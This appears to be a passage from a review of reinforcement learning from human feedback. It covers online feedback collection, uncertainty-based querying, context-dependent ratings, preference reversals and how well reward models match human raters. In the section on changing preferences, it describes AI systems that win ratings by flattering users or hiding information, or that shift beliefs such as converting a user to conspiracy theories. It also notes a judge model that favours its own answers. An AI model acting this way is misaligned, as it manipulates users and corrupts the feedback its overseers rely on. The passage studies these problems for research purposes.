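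The reward model still stays fixed within each round, so a policy can move beyond what it judges accurately before the next batch of feedback arrives. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta, which trained 15 successive versions of a model for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long test with users, a measure of how much active users engaged with the model fell by 2.9%. Meta could tell that the reward model's prediction was wrong only because it also measured what users did. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions did better.

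### New outputs without new judgements

Online training makes two changes. The policy trains on its own latest outputs, and people judge those outputs. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, studied only the first change. In their online method, the policy keeps writing new replies, but a preference model fitted to the original comparisons judges them, and nobody collects new labels. Their offline method trains the policy directly on the original replies. A larger model, in place of people, labelled the original comparisons and judged the results.

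The online method did better on all four datasets. At the same KL divergence (distance from the starting policy), its replies generally won more often, and its best result was higher. This is surprising because both methods had the same information about the simulated human's preferences.

Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap and concluded that a policy learns best from replies close to those it would currently write. To test whether the online method does better because it sees a wider variety of replies, they saved every reply and judgement from an online run, shuffled them, and gave them to the offline method, which improved little on most datasets. To test whether the original replies were too poor to learn from, they tried replies from a fully trained online policy, which did not help either. Larger policies narrowed the gap only slowly. The offline method did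 improve when at least one reply in each pair came from the policy's starting point.

Some of the benefit of online training comes from practising on new outputs, which makes better use of old judgements. A predictor can judge those outputs without asking anyone, so developers can get this part of the benefit without collecting more feedback. But the old judgements became less relevant as the policy moved away from the original data. The preference model agreed with the simulated human less and less, and with enough training the replies got worse under both methods.

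### Asking where the predictor is unsure

If people's answers are scarce, developers can save them for the questions where the predictor most needs help. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind with Gemma, a language model with nine billion parameters. They gave the reward model 100 small additional networks, each of which makes its own prediction. For every prompt, the policy writes 16 replies, which form 120 possible pairs, and the system asks about the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most:

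$$(y_1, y_2) = \arg\max_{y, y'} \operatorname{Var}_z\left[P_z(y \succ y')\right]$$

Here $P_z$ is the prediction of network $z$. If all 100 networks give a reply a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero because the predictions match, and the system has little reason to ask a person. If half of them predict 90% and half 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and a person's answer would show which half is right. For one prompt, which asks whether a comment is positive or negative, the least useful pair of replies was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral".

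The system updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 answers. With fewer than 20,000 answers, it matched an offline method that had used 200,000. Updating after every batch also beat the offline method when the system picked its questions at random, so the choice of questions accounts for only part of the reduction. The paper also projects that the system would need a million answers to match the offline method with a billion. This projection extends two fitted curves well past the 200,000 answers in the experiment, so it is much less certain than the tenfold reduction.

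The "human" in these experiments is a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older and larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. It draws each choice at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so its answers are noisy in the way the formula assumes. The same reward model also judges the final replies, so the tenfold saving applies to learning the reward model's preferences. Asghari and colleagues chose a simulator much larger than the policy, hoping its choices would be complex enough for the results to carry over to people, but they did not test this.

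Christiano and colleagues also chose questions by disagreement, using three reward models instead of 100 networks, and found that on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. The pairs that predictors disagree on may also be hard or confusing for people. Tests with the simulator would not reveal this problem, because confusion doesn't affect its answers.

### Cost and delay

Better questions weaken the objection that asking people is too expensive. At a dollar per judgement, the low end of Lambert's estimate for 2026, 20,000 answers cost $20,000 and 200,000 cost $200,000. Delay is harder to reduce. Collecting 20,000 answers in batches of 64 takes about 313 updates, and each update has to wait for the one before. If raters took an hour to return each batch, training would spend 13 days waiting for them, whereas the simulator returns answers immediately.

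Even the lower price may be too high for smaller groups. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write in *RLHF Workflow* that online human feedback is usually infeasible for open-source projects. They built a preference model from public datasets and used it instead of people to judge the policy's new replies, as Tang and colleagues did.

Ziegler and colleagues could afford to ask people throughout training, but they regretted collecting labels continuously. Label collection, reward model fitting and policy training all ran at the same time, so a fault in any of them broke the whole process. Raters were also hard to check, because the reward model might already have learned from a careless rater's answers by the time the team identified that person.

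In Ziegler and colleagues' work on summarisation, the online model copied 71% of its sentences whole from the original text on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some may have used copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. Ziegler and colleagues say online collection made this harder to notice and correct. Asking people throughout training keeps the policy close to what raters reward, including their shortcuts. They recommended collecting labels in batches and leaving the reward model unchanged between them, which gives time to check the answers.

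Later rounds can also yield less information for the same price. As the Llama 2 models improved, raters more often judged two replies to be about equally good. The Anthropic team's final reward model matched the raters' choice 74% of the time on its base data but only 67% on replies from trained policies.

### When training steers its own data

Asking raters about the current policy's output can also leave some of the reward model's mistakes uncorrected. The reward model shapes the policy, which produces the outputs raters see next. If the reward model overrates a feature, that feature becomes common in later comparisons, and raters can correct the mistake. But if it underrates something good, the policy stops producing it, and raters may never get the chance to say they like it.

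Suppose half of a policy's letters to a landlord are polite and half are firm, and the reward model scores the polite ones too low. In 1,000 random pairs of letters, about 500 would pair a polite letter with a firm one. Once training has cut the polite letters to 1%, only about 20 would, and at 0.01%, most batches of 1,000 pairs would contain no such pair. Raters could then compare firm letters for months without correcting the reward model's error.

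*PARL* (2023) argues that earlier training methods neglected how the goal depends on data the policy generates. It treats learning the reward model and training the policy as linked problems, so that each change to the reward model accounts for how the policy will respond. It reports better results than existing methods on simulated robotics tasks.

Simpler precautions keep some variety in the comparisons. The Anthropic team worried that training would narrow the range of replies, so it showed raters outputs from several stages of training and several rounds at once. Keeping the old comparisons, as Meta did for Llama 3, preserves what raters said about polite letters when the policy still wrote them. Choosing questions by uncertainty is of limited help, because the system can choose only among the replies the policy writes. If all 16 letters are firm, it cannot ask raters about a polite one,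 however uncertain the reward model's scores for polite letters are.

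## The case that there is no fixed human feedback to predict

One view is that a judgement depends on who gives it, when, and how they are asked, so there is no function from outputs to feedback for developers to learn in advance. Predicting raters' answers and asking for them throughout training both assume instead that an output has a rating that raters could give, and differ over when to collect it.

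### One step, three ratings

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people rate the same action differently after seeing different behaviour. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

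The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog then performed at that level for two rounds. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs took a safe detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe route. In the third round every dog took the detour. Its first step was therefore identical in all three groups, but the ratings were not:

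| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to reward the step, and those in the other two groups tended to punish it. The bad-dog group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Ratings also varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 21 to 25 points.

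A predictor given only the step, and not the dog's history, would have to predict the same number for all three groups. The average of the three means is about −6, which has the wrong sign for the bad-dog group. More ratings would make that average more precise, but its sign would still be wrong for that group.

### Feedback relative to current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's feedback resembles the advantage function, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

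$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action and $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. $Q$ is the expected total score if the learner takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. $V$ is the expected total score if it follows its policy from the start. The advantage is positive when an action is better than what the learner usually does, and negative when it is worse.

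A trainer can therefore praise an action at first and punish it later. Suppose a chatbot can answer the tenant with an insulting letter worth 2 points, a vague letter worth 5 or a clear letter worth 9. At first it nearly always writes insulting letters, and training gradually replaces them with clear ones. If $p$ is the share of clear letters, then $V = 2 + 7p$, and an occasional vague letter has an advantage of $3 - 7p$.

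| Share of clear letters | Usual score ($V$) | Feedback on a vague letter | Feedback on a clear letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | +3 | +7 |
| 50% | 5.5 | −0.5 | +3.5 |
| 100% | 9 | −4 | 0 |

A vague letter gets praise until about 43% of the letters are clear, and criticism after that. Praise for a clear letter fades to nothing as clear letters become normal. MacGlashan and colleagues consider both patterns useful for teaching, because they direct the learner towards the next improvement and let the trainer stop rewarding what the learner already does well.

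A predictor can therefore be wrong about an output that raters have already seen, even without any distribution shift. If it was fitted at the start of training, it would still predict +3 for the vague letter after people had begun to rate it −4.

Comparisons are less exposed to this problem than ratings of single outputs. The usual score $V$ is the same for both letters in a pair, so it cancels:

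$$A(\text{vague}) - A(\text{insulting}) = Q(\text{vague}) - Q(\text{insulting}) = 3$$

If feedback followed the advantage function exactly, improving the policy would invalidate old thumbs-up ratings but not old comparisons between single replies. In longer tasks, even the comparisons could change, because $Q$ depends on what the policy does next.

The advantage function doesn't fit all the dog ratings, however. An alright dog that takes its usual detour does no better or worse than usual, so its step should have received a rating of about 0 instead of −18.3. Those participants may have judged the step partly against the shortest route.

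MacGlashan and colleagues also showed on a wheeled robot that praise can weaken a behaviour when a program treats such feedback as a fixed score. Their trainer used an existing method, TAMER, to teach the robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay. When the robot later saw both objects, it correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it one more reward, it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying. The researchers' own method, COACH, adds feedback directly to the tendency to repeat an action, so any reward strengthens that tendency. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. One of the researchers did all the training, so this demonstrates the fault but doesn't measure how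 common it is.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Psychologists showed more than fifty years ago that people can rank two options differently when they compare them directly than when they score each one separately. If people had settled preferences, both methods would rank a pair of outputs the same way.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

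Of the 173 students, 127 contradicted themselves every time they chose the safe bet, by later putting a higher price on the long shot. These weren't careless choices between bets the students found equal. On a scale of preference strength from 1 to 4, the students' choices of the safe bet averaged 3.10 when they later contradicted them and 3.06 when they didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more. On average the students priced safe bets 7 cents below their expected value and long shots $3.56 above it, which would mean prices of $3.88 and $7.50 for the pair above.

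The pattern also appeared when people played for money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) recorded 229 choices of the safe bet in a Las Vegas casino. In 185 of them (81%), the player later priced the long shot higher. A general habit of asking high prices cannot explain this, because the predicted reversal also occurred with bets that lose money on average. Players who had chosen the long shot from such a pair usually offered to pay more to get rid of it than to get rid of the safe bet.

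Lichtenstein and Slovic also recorded an interview with a student who had three times chosen a near-certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600, yet valued the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. Lichtenstein showed him that he would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for 401. He would then own neither bet and have lost 149 points, and she could repeat the trades. The student saw the problem but still preferred to play the safe bet, and he felt that a price below 400 for the long shot would be false.

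Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, concludes from two decades of such findings that people often construct a preference while they answer, instead of reporting one they already had. The effect also appears outside gambling. In one experiment he describes, 67% of people choosing between two road safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied that only 4% would pick the one that saved more lives.

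AI raters may also reverse their preferences, favouring one essay when they compare two side by side and the other when they score each out of ten. Reversals may be less common with essays, though, because there is no dollar figure to pull the score towards it. When Slovic and two colleagues replaced some cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Economists eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but people who rate chatbot replies seldom work under such conditions. Slovic also applies the theory mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and a rater doesn't need to construct a preference to check whether a letter cites a real law.

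### Wrong models of human choice

Even when people do have stable preferences, a developer can misread them by using the wrong formula for how they choose. When Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model to choices between clips, they assumed that people favour the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

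$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^{*}(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^{*}(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at each step and $V^{*}$ is the total reward that the best policy could still earn from a given position.

For example, a robot might start five steps from its goal and lose one point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will split evenly between them. The regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$ for the clip towards the goal and $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$ for the clip away from it. If the formula uses negative regret instead of total reward, it predicts that people will choose the clip towards the goal 98% of the time, which is much more plausible.

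Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 judgements from 50 people, who had learned the rules of a simulated delivery task and then compared clips of the van. The average prediction loss was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Very roughly, the models assigned probabilities of 54% and 57% to people's actual answers. The regret model is better, but it still leaves much of people's behaviour unexplained. Both models produced near-perfect driving with plenty of data, but the regret model did so more often when there was less.

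The usual formula depends only on the difference in total reward between two clips, so it can also fail to identify the task. If the true reward is −1 per step, a learned reward of +1 per step fits people's choices between clips of equal length just as well. But a robot that receives +1 for every step does best by never reaching the goal. The regret model can distinguish these two rewards because they make different actions optimal.

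Regret is the negative of the advantage function, summed over the clip and measured against the best possible policy instead of the learner's current one. By this measure, everyone should have given the virtual dog's detour the same negative rating. That fits the ratings from people who had seen an alright or a good dog, but not from those who had seen a bad one. The advantage measured against the dog's current policy fits the ratings from the bad and good groups, but not the alright group. People seem to have used some mixture of the two measures, so neither is enough alone. If people's choices do reflect an advantage, developers who use the standard formula learn that advantage and treat it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) investigates the consequences of this mistake.

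People may apply different standards depending on how they are asked. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or its result, and that instructions or the rating screen can push them towards one or the other. The two can differ, as when someone makes a poor decision to buy a lottery ticket and happens to win. Ratings can also change once people know the result.

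### Why a perfect predictor may not reveal the preference

A program could predict every answer a rater will ever give and still not show what the rater wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by splitting a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour:

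$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, and show that every possible reward function $R$ fits it when combined with some planner $p$. For example, a rater who always picks the firm letter over the polite one may prefer firm letters and choose well, prefer polite letters and choose wrongly every time, or have no preference and pick firm letters out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices in every future comparison, so more comparisons cannot show which one is correct.

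Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that choosing the simplest one doesn't solve the problem. Reversing someone's apparent wants adds only two minus signs to the program, one on $R$ and one on $p$, so the opposite explanation is about equally simple. An explanation with no human error is simpler still, because it can treat whatever the person does as what the person wanted. A realistic explanation has to describe people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, though, and the simplicity results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

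Everyone assumes that raters don't always choose the opposite of what they want, but the raters' choices alone could never confirm this. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption, and they argue that people must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

Preference reversals are harder to settle this way. A student who chooses the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot may really prefer the safe bet and be distracted by the $16 when setting a price. Or the student may really prefer the long shot and be put off by the likely loss when choosing. Slovic points out that calling the price too high doesn't make the choice the true preference. A good predictor could forecast both answers, but its developers would still have to decide which to train on.

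### When the system changes the person

An AI system may change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's successive preferences the system should then serve. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob scores conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the system shows him conspiracy theories, he starts to believe in them, and from then on he scores them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

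If each step counts according to Bob's view at the time, leaving him alone for $H$ steps earns $10H$ points. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

Leaving Bob alone scores higher over two steps, by 20 points to 0, but converting him scores higher over three, by 100 to 30. His later ratings are sincere, so an accurate predictor of his feedback would favour converting him.

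If developers counted only Bob's original preferences, the system would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that fitting a reward model once and then training against it can amount to this. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developers collected his ratings, the system would keep him that way, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts. Serving original preferences can also lead people into lives they come to dislike. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

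Counting only a person's final preferences gives the system even more freedom to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots resembles this rule, because raters judge a reply after it has influenced them. A reply can then win a comparison by flattering the rater or hiding information.

They compare eight rules and find that each can either encourage unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. One rule uses the preferences a person would have had without the AI system, which is close to the remedy discussed earlier for Christiano's imaginary Hugh. Under that rule, the system would get no credit for changing someone's preferences for the better, as a tutor or therapist might. The most cautious rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if it did nothing, so in Bob's case the system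 could only do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues give the same scores to Diana, whose case is very different from Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob. A rule based only on the scores has to treat both cases alike, so telling them apart requires a further judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

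These are invented examples with numbers chosen to create a conflict. They prove that each rule can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without settling whose preferences count.

### Giving the predictor the context

Defenders of prediction can respond that a predictor should also take the context as an input. It would then produce a score $r(x,y,c)$ instead of $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply, and $c$ describes the rater, the wording of the question and what the policy has done before.

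Much of the evidence for unstable feedback supports this reply, because feedback that depends on its context in a regular way is still predictable. MacGlashan and colleagues predicted that people who had seen a bad dog would rate the step more highly, and Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to produce preference reversals. The claim that there is nothing to learn is therefore too strong, but the dog ratings count against a predictor that is given only the output, as standard reward models are.

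Predicting feedback in context requires more human judgements. With three stages of training, two question formats and four groups of raters, there are 24 combinations, so 24,000 judgements would provide only 1,000 for each. A model can apply what it learns from one combination to another, but only if the two are similar. Developers can easily record the question format and the version of the policy, but not a rater's mood or expectations. They also have no ratings from people who have got used to the finished policy, because it doesn't exist yet. They must either extrapolate or keep collecting ratings during training.

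Using one rating screen throughout would keep part of the context constant, which should make raters' answers on that screen easier to predict. But those answers would come from comparing replies, and users normally see only one.

Even if a predictor were right in every context, developers would still have to choose which context to use, because training needs one score for each reply. Carroll and colleagues discuss this choice in their answer to the same proposal. If developers always use the person's current state of mind, they return to the rule under which the system converts Bob, because the system can then change $c$. If they hold $c$ fixed, they have to decide whose state of mind to use, and at what time.

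Christiano's proposal makes such a choice by asking what Hugh would conclude after a few hours at his desk. Developers can test predictions of that judgement, but the identification problem implies that they cannot show from people's behaviour alone that it is the one that should count. Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could avoid the choice by finding a person's one "true" reward function. Nobody has a complete model of human bias with which to correct ordinary answers, or a way to make a real person fully informed and impartial.

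For many requests, it hardly matters which version of a person's feedback is predicted. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a spelling mistake will want the same correction in any mood and on any rating screen. The choice matters much more in a long conversation about health, money or politics, where the chatbot's replies can change what the user wants.

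## How accurately models predict people's ratings of AI output

Raters disagree with one another, so no feedback predictor can match every vote. A reward model that predicts a rater's choice correctly 70% of the time could be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how often two raters make the same choice.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose that for every pair of replies, a share $p$ of raters prefers one reply and the rest prefer the other, with $p$ at least one half. Two raters picked at random agree when both side with the majority or both with the minority:

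$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The best possible predictor always names the majority's choice, so it is right about a single vote with probability $p$. Rearranging gives

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If two raters agree 75% of the time, the probability $p$ that a rater picks the majority's choice is about 0.85, so even a perfect predictor gets about 15% of votes wrong. It is still more accurate than using a second rater's vote to predict the first's, because either rater may be in the minority.

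The 85% ceiling holds only if all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on half the pairs and raters split evenly on the other half. Two raters then agree on all the easy pairs and half the hard ones, which is still 75% overall. But the best predictor is right only 75% of the time, because it can only guess on the hard pairs. Other mixes of difficulty that produce 75% agreement put the ceiling between 75% and 85%. Developers need several votes on each pair to estimate the ceiling more precisely.

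These limits apply to predicting individual votes. The majority vote of a large panel is much more stable, and a predictor could in principle match it every time.

How often people agree in their ratings varies with the task. In a double-blind check for *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people agreed on about 80% of pairs of legal answers. Annotators of long research reports for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) agreed 63% of the time before discussing their differences and about 85% afterward. The 63% figure is the relevant one for a program that predicts what a rater working alone will choose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a large collection of rated conversations, identical content received ratings across the whole scale. The paper suggests that people may have no real preference about a routine greeting or a plain factual answer.

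Agreement also depends on who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged every pair. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other, and so did the two experts. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. A predictor that matched the crowd workers perfectly would be wrong about the experts on that 23.6%, and collecting more crowd votes would not help.

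Averaging can hide these differences. Both groups ranked the six AI models in MultiPref in the same order, though Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would change in at least one place 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking is not evidence that different raters would give it the same training labels.

### Reward models on standard benchmarks

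*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. In most categories, a reward model has to score the one good reply above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model in the published ranking, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic replies but only 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

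Rater disagreement doesn't limit these scores, because most of the right answers don't come from votes. A program checks whether a reply avoided the letter "u", for example, and the researchers inspected every mathematics problem by hand. Malik and colleagues chose this design partly because preferences are subjective. Their benchmark is therefore a much better test of whether a reward model recognises a correct reply than of whether it predicts which of two correct replies a person would like.

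*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of an older and much smaller reward model with people's choices in 160,800 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Before training on this dataset, the model scored the reply people had chosen higher in 57% of pairs. After training, it did so in 74%, even though it was tested on the same pairs it had been trained on. On 8% of the pairs, training turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

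Some of those votes may have been mistakes. When Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the same dialogues, its labels matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. The two models may have disagreed with the raters because some votes were careless, or because both models judged helpfulness by a standard the raters didn't share. One vote per pair isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

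### When people want different things

Most reward-model benchmarks label one reply as better for everyone. Suppose 60% of tenants want a detailed letter to their landlord and 40% want a short one. If the benchmark labels the majority's choice as better, a reward model that always favours detail scores 100% but is wrong for 40% of tenants. It might also favour the detailed letter even when a tenant has asked for a short one.

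*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is designed to expose this error by making the best reply depend on the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four replies that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four prompts, each meant to make a different reply the best one. In a task about defining armed robbery, a prompt asking for a precise legal definition suits a short, formal reply, while one asking for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop suits a long, casual reply.

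A reward model that ranks replies the same way regardless of the prompt would score exactly at chance on this test, which is 50% on pairs and 25% at choosing the best of four. Each pair of replies appears with one prompt that favours the first and another that favours the second, so a fixed ranking is right in only one of the two cases.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and judging set-ups. The best scores were 69.97% at choosing between two replies and 49.27% at choosing among four. If errors were independent, a model that was right on 70% of pairs would choose correctly among four replies only about 34% of the time, because it would have to get three comparisons right. The higher figure suggests that errors cluster on certain prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the best score on pairs, chose the right reply out of four 49.2% of the time, compared with an overall score of 78.4%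 on *RewardBench 2*. The two benchmarks use different tasks, but the drop shows that a high score on one is a poor guide to performance on the other.

Rewording the prompt also changed how the models ranked replies. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of each prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four replies in the same order under all three wordings only 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a far larger language model that ranked all four replies at once, was about as accurate but gave identical rankings only 16% of the time.

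Language models wrote all the replies and the tailored prompts, and people checked a random 20% of the tasks. Zhou and Li give no score for human judges on the same test, so we can't tell how much of the 30% shortfall on pairs a better model could eliminate. The test is also easier than real use in one respect, because each prompt signals what the user wants, which many real users don't mention.

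### Simulated raters and domain experts

Researchers often check a simulated rater by comparing its agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Besides the legal benchmark, two projects report both figures for comparisons between pieces of work. *GDPval* (2025) tests AI on tasks from paid occupations, and its experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked people to compare AI-generated research reports. The ceilings below treat every verdict as a choice between two options.

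| Source | Two people agree | Ceiling for a single vote | Automated rater agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LegalRewardBench* | about 80% | 80–89% | about 80% |
| *GDPval* | 71% | 71–82% | 66% |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 58% | 58–70% | 68% |

The rate at which two people agree is the lowest possible value for the ceiling on accuracy, so an automated rater that matches it may still have room to improve. The *GDPval* grader, which its developers trained for this task, agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. The judge of research reports did better than a second expert and came close to the highest possible ceiling, but the test had only 50 human judgements on ten pairs of reports, and the margin of error on its result runs from 54% to 80%.

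Stronger models tend to do better. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, such as novelty and soundness. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. If each expert's score is a shared judgement plus independent noise, a perfect predictor of the shared part would correlate with a single expert at $\sqrt{0.57}$, or about 0.75. GPT-6 Astra therefore predicted the experts' scores about as well as another expert would, but there was probably still room for improvement.

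Other expert tasks gave weaker results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how well AI agents plan experiments. Its automated judge's scores correlated with those of two experts at 0.41 and 0.54, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.73. The sample was only 60 plans, and the margins of error overlap. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), automated grades came within ten percentage points of a person's grade 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for two people grading the same answer.

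The clearest failure is in medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists compared AI tools' answers to doctors' questions, and three language models repeated the comparisons. The models generally picked the same best tool as the specialists but ranked the others differently. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings match, and is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Compared with the specialists' rankings, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.47 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.27. GPT-5.5 scored −0.20, largely because it favoured its own answers. Pooling the three models' verdicts gave −0.07. Pooling would have helped if the models' errors had been independent, so this result suggests that the models made some of the same errors.

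Simulated raters match people best when the criteria require little judgement. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, grades work on items such as a computed value or a required field. Its automated grader agreed with people on 96.2% of verdicts, and people agreed with each other on 99.8%.

Models seem more accurate when researchers compare them with a pooled human verdict, because pooling removes some of the noise in individual ratings. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026), three language models matched the majority vote of three researchers 92.5–94.5% of the time. *SteuerLLM* (2026) had three people with a tax law background grade statements about German tax law. All three gave the same grade to only 3 of 20 statements, but the automated grades correlated well with the human average, with a Kendall's tau of 0.72.

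Models can predict ratings reasonably well even on a sensitive subject when the questions are narrow. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared language models with two clinically trained raters on three aspects of emotional support, including soothing the user. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with the average of the two raters was between 0.63 and 0.72. But on the hardest aspect, endorsement, the two raters agreed with each other at only 0.40, so their average is an unreliable standard for that aspect.

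How well a model appears to predict ratings can also depend on whether it is compared with crowd workers or experts. Jha found that three language models agreed with crowd workers more often than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two models were closer to experts than to crowd workers on three of four qualities of a summary. The crowd workers in that study did not distinguish between the four qualities, which may explain the difference. A claim that a simulated rater "agrees with people" therefore means little unless it specifies which people and what they judged.

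### Length, style and position

People share some of the biases of simulated raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that people tend to prefer longer replies and replies that flatter them. A reward model that reproduces this tendency is predicting ratings correctly, even if its developers wish the raters had chosen differently. The bias causes prediction errors only if it is stronger or weaker in the model than in the raters.

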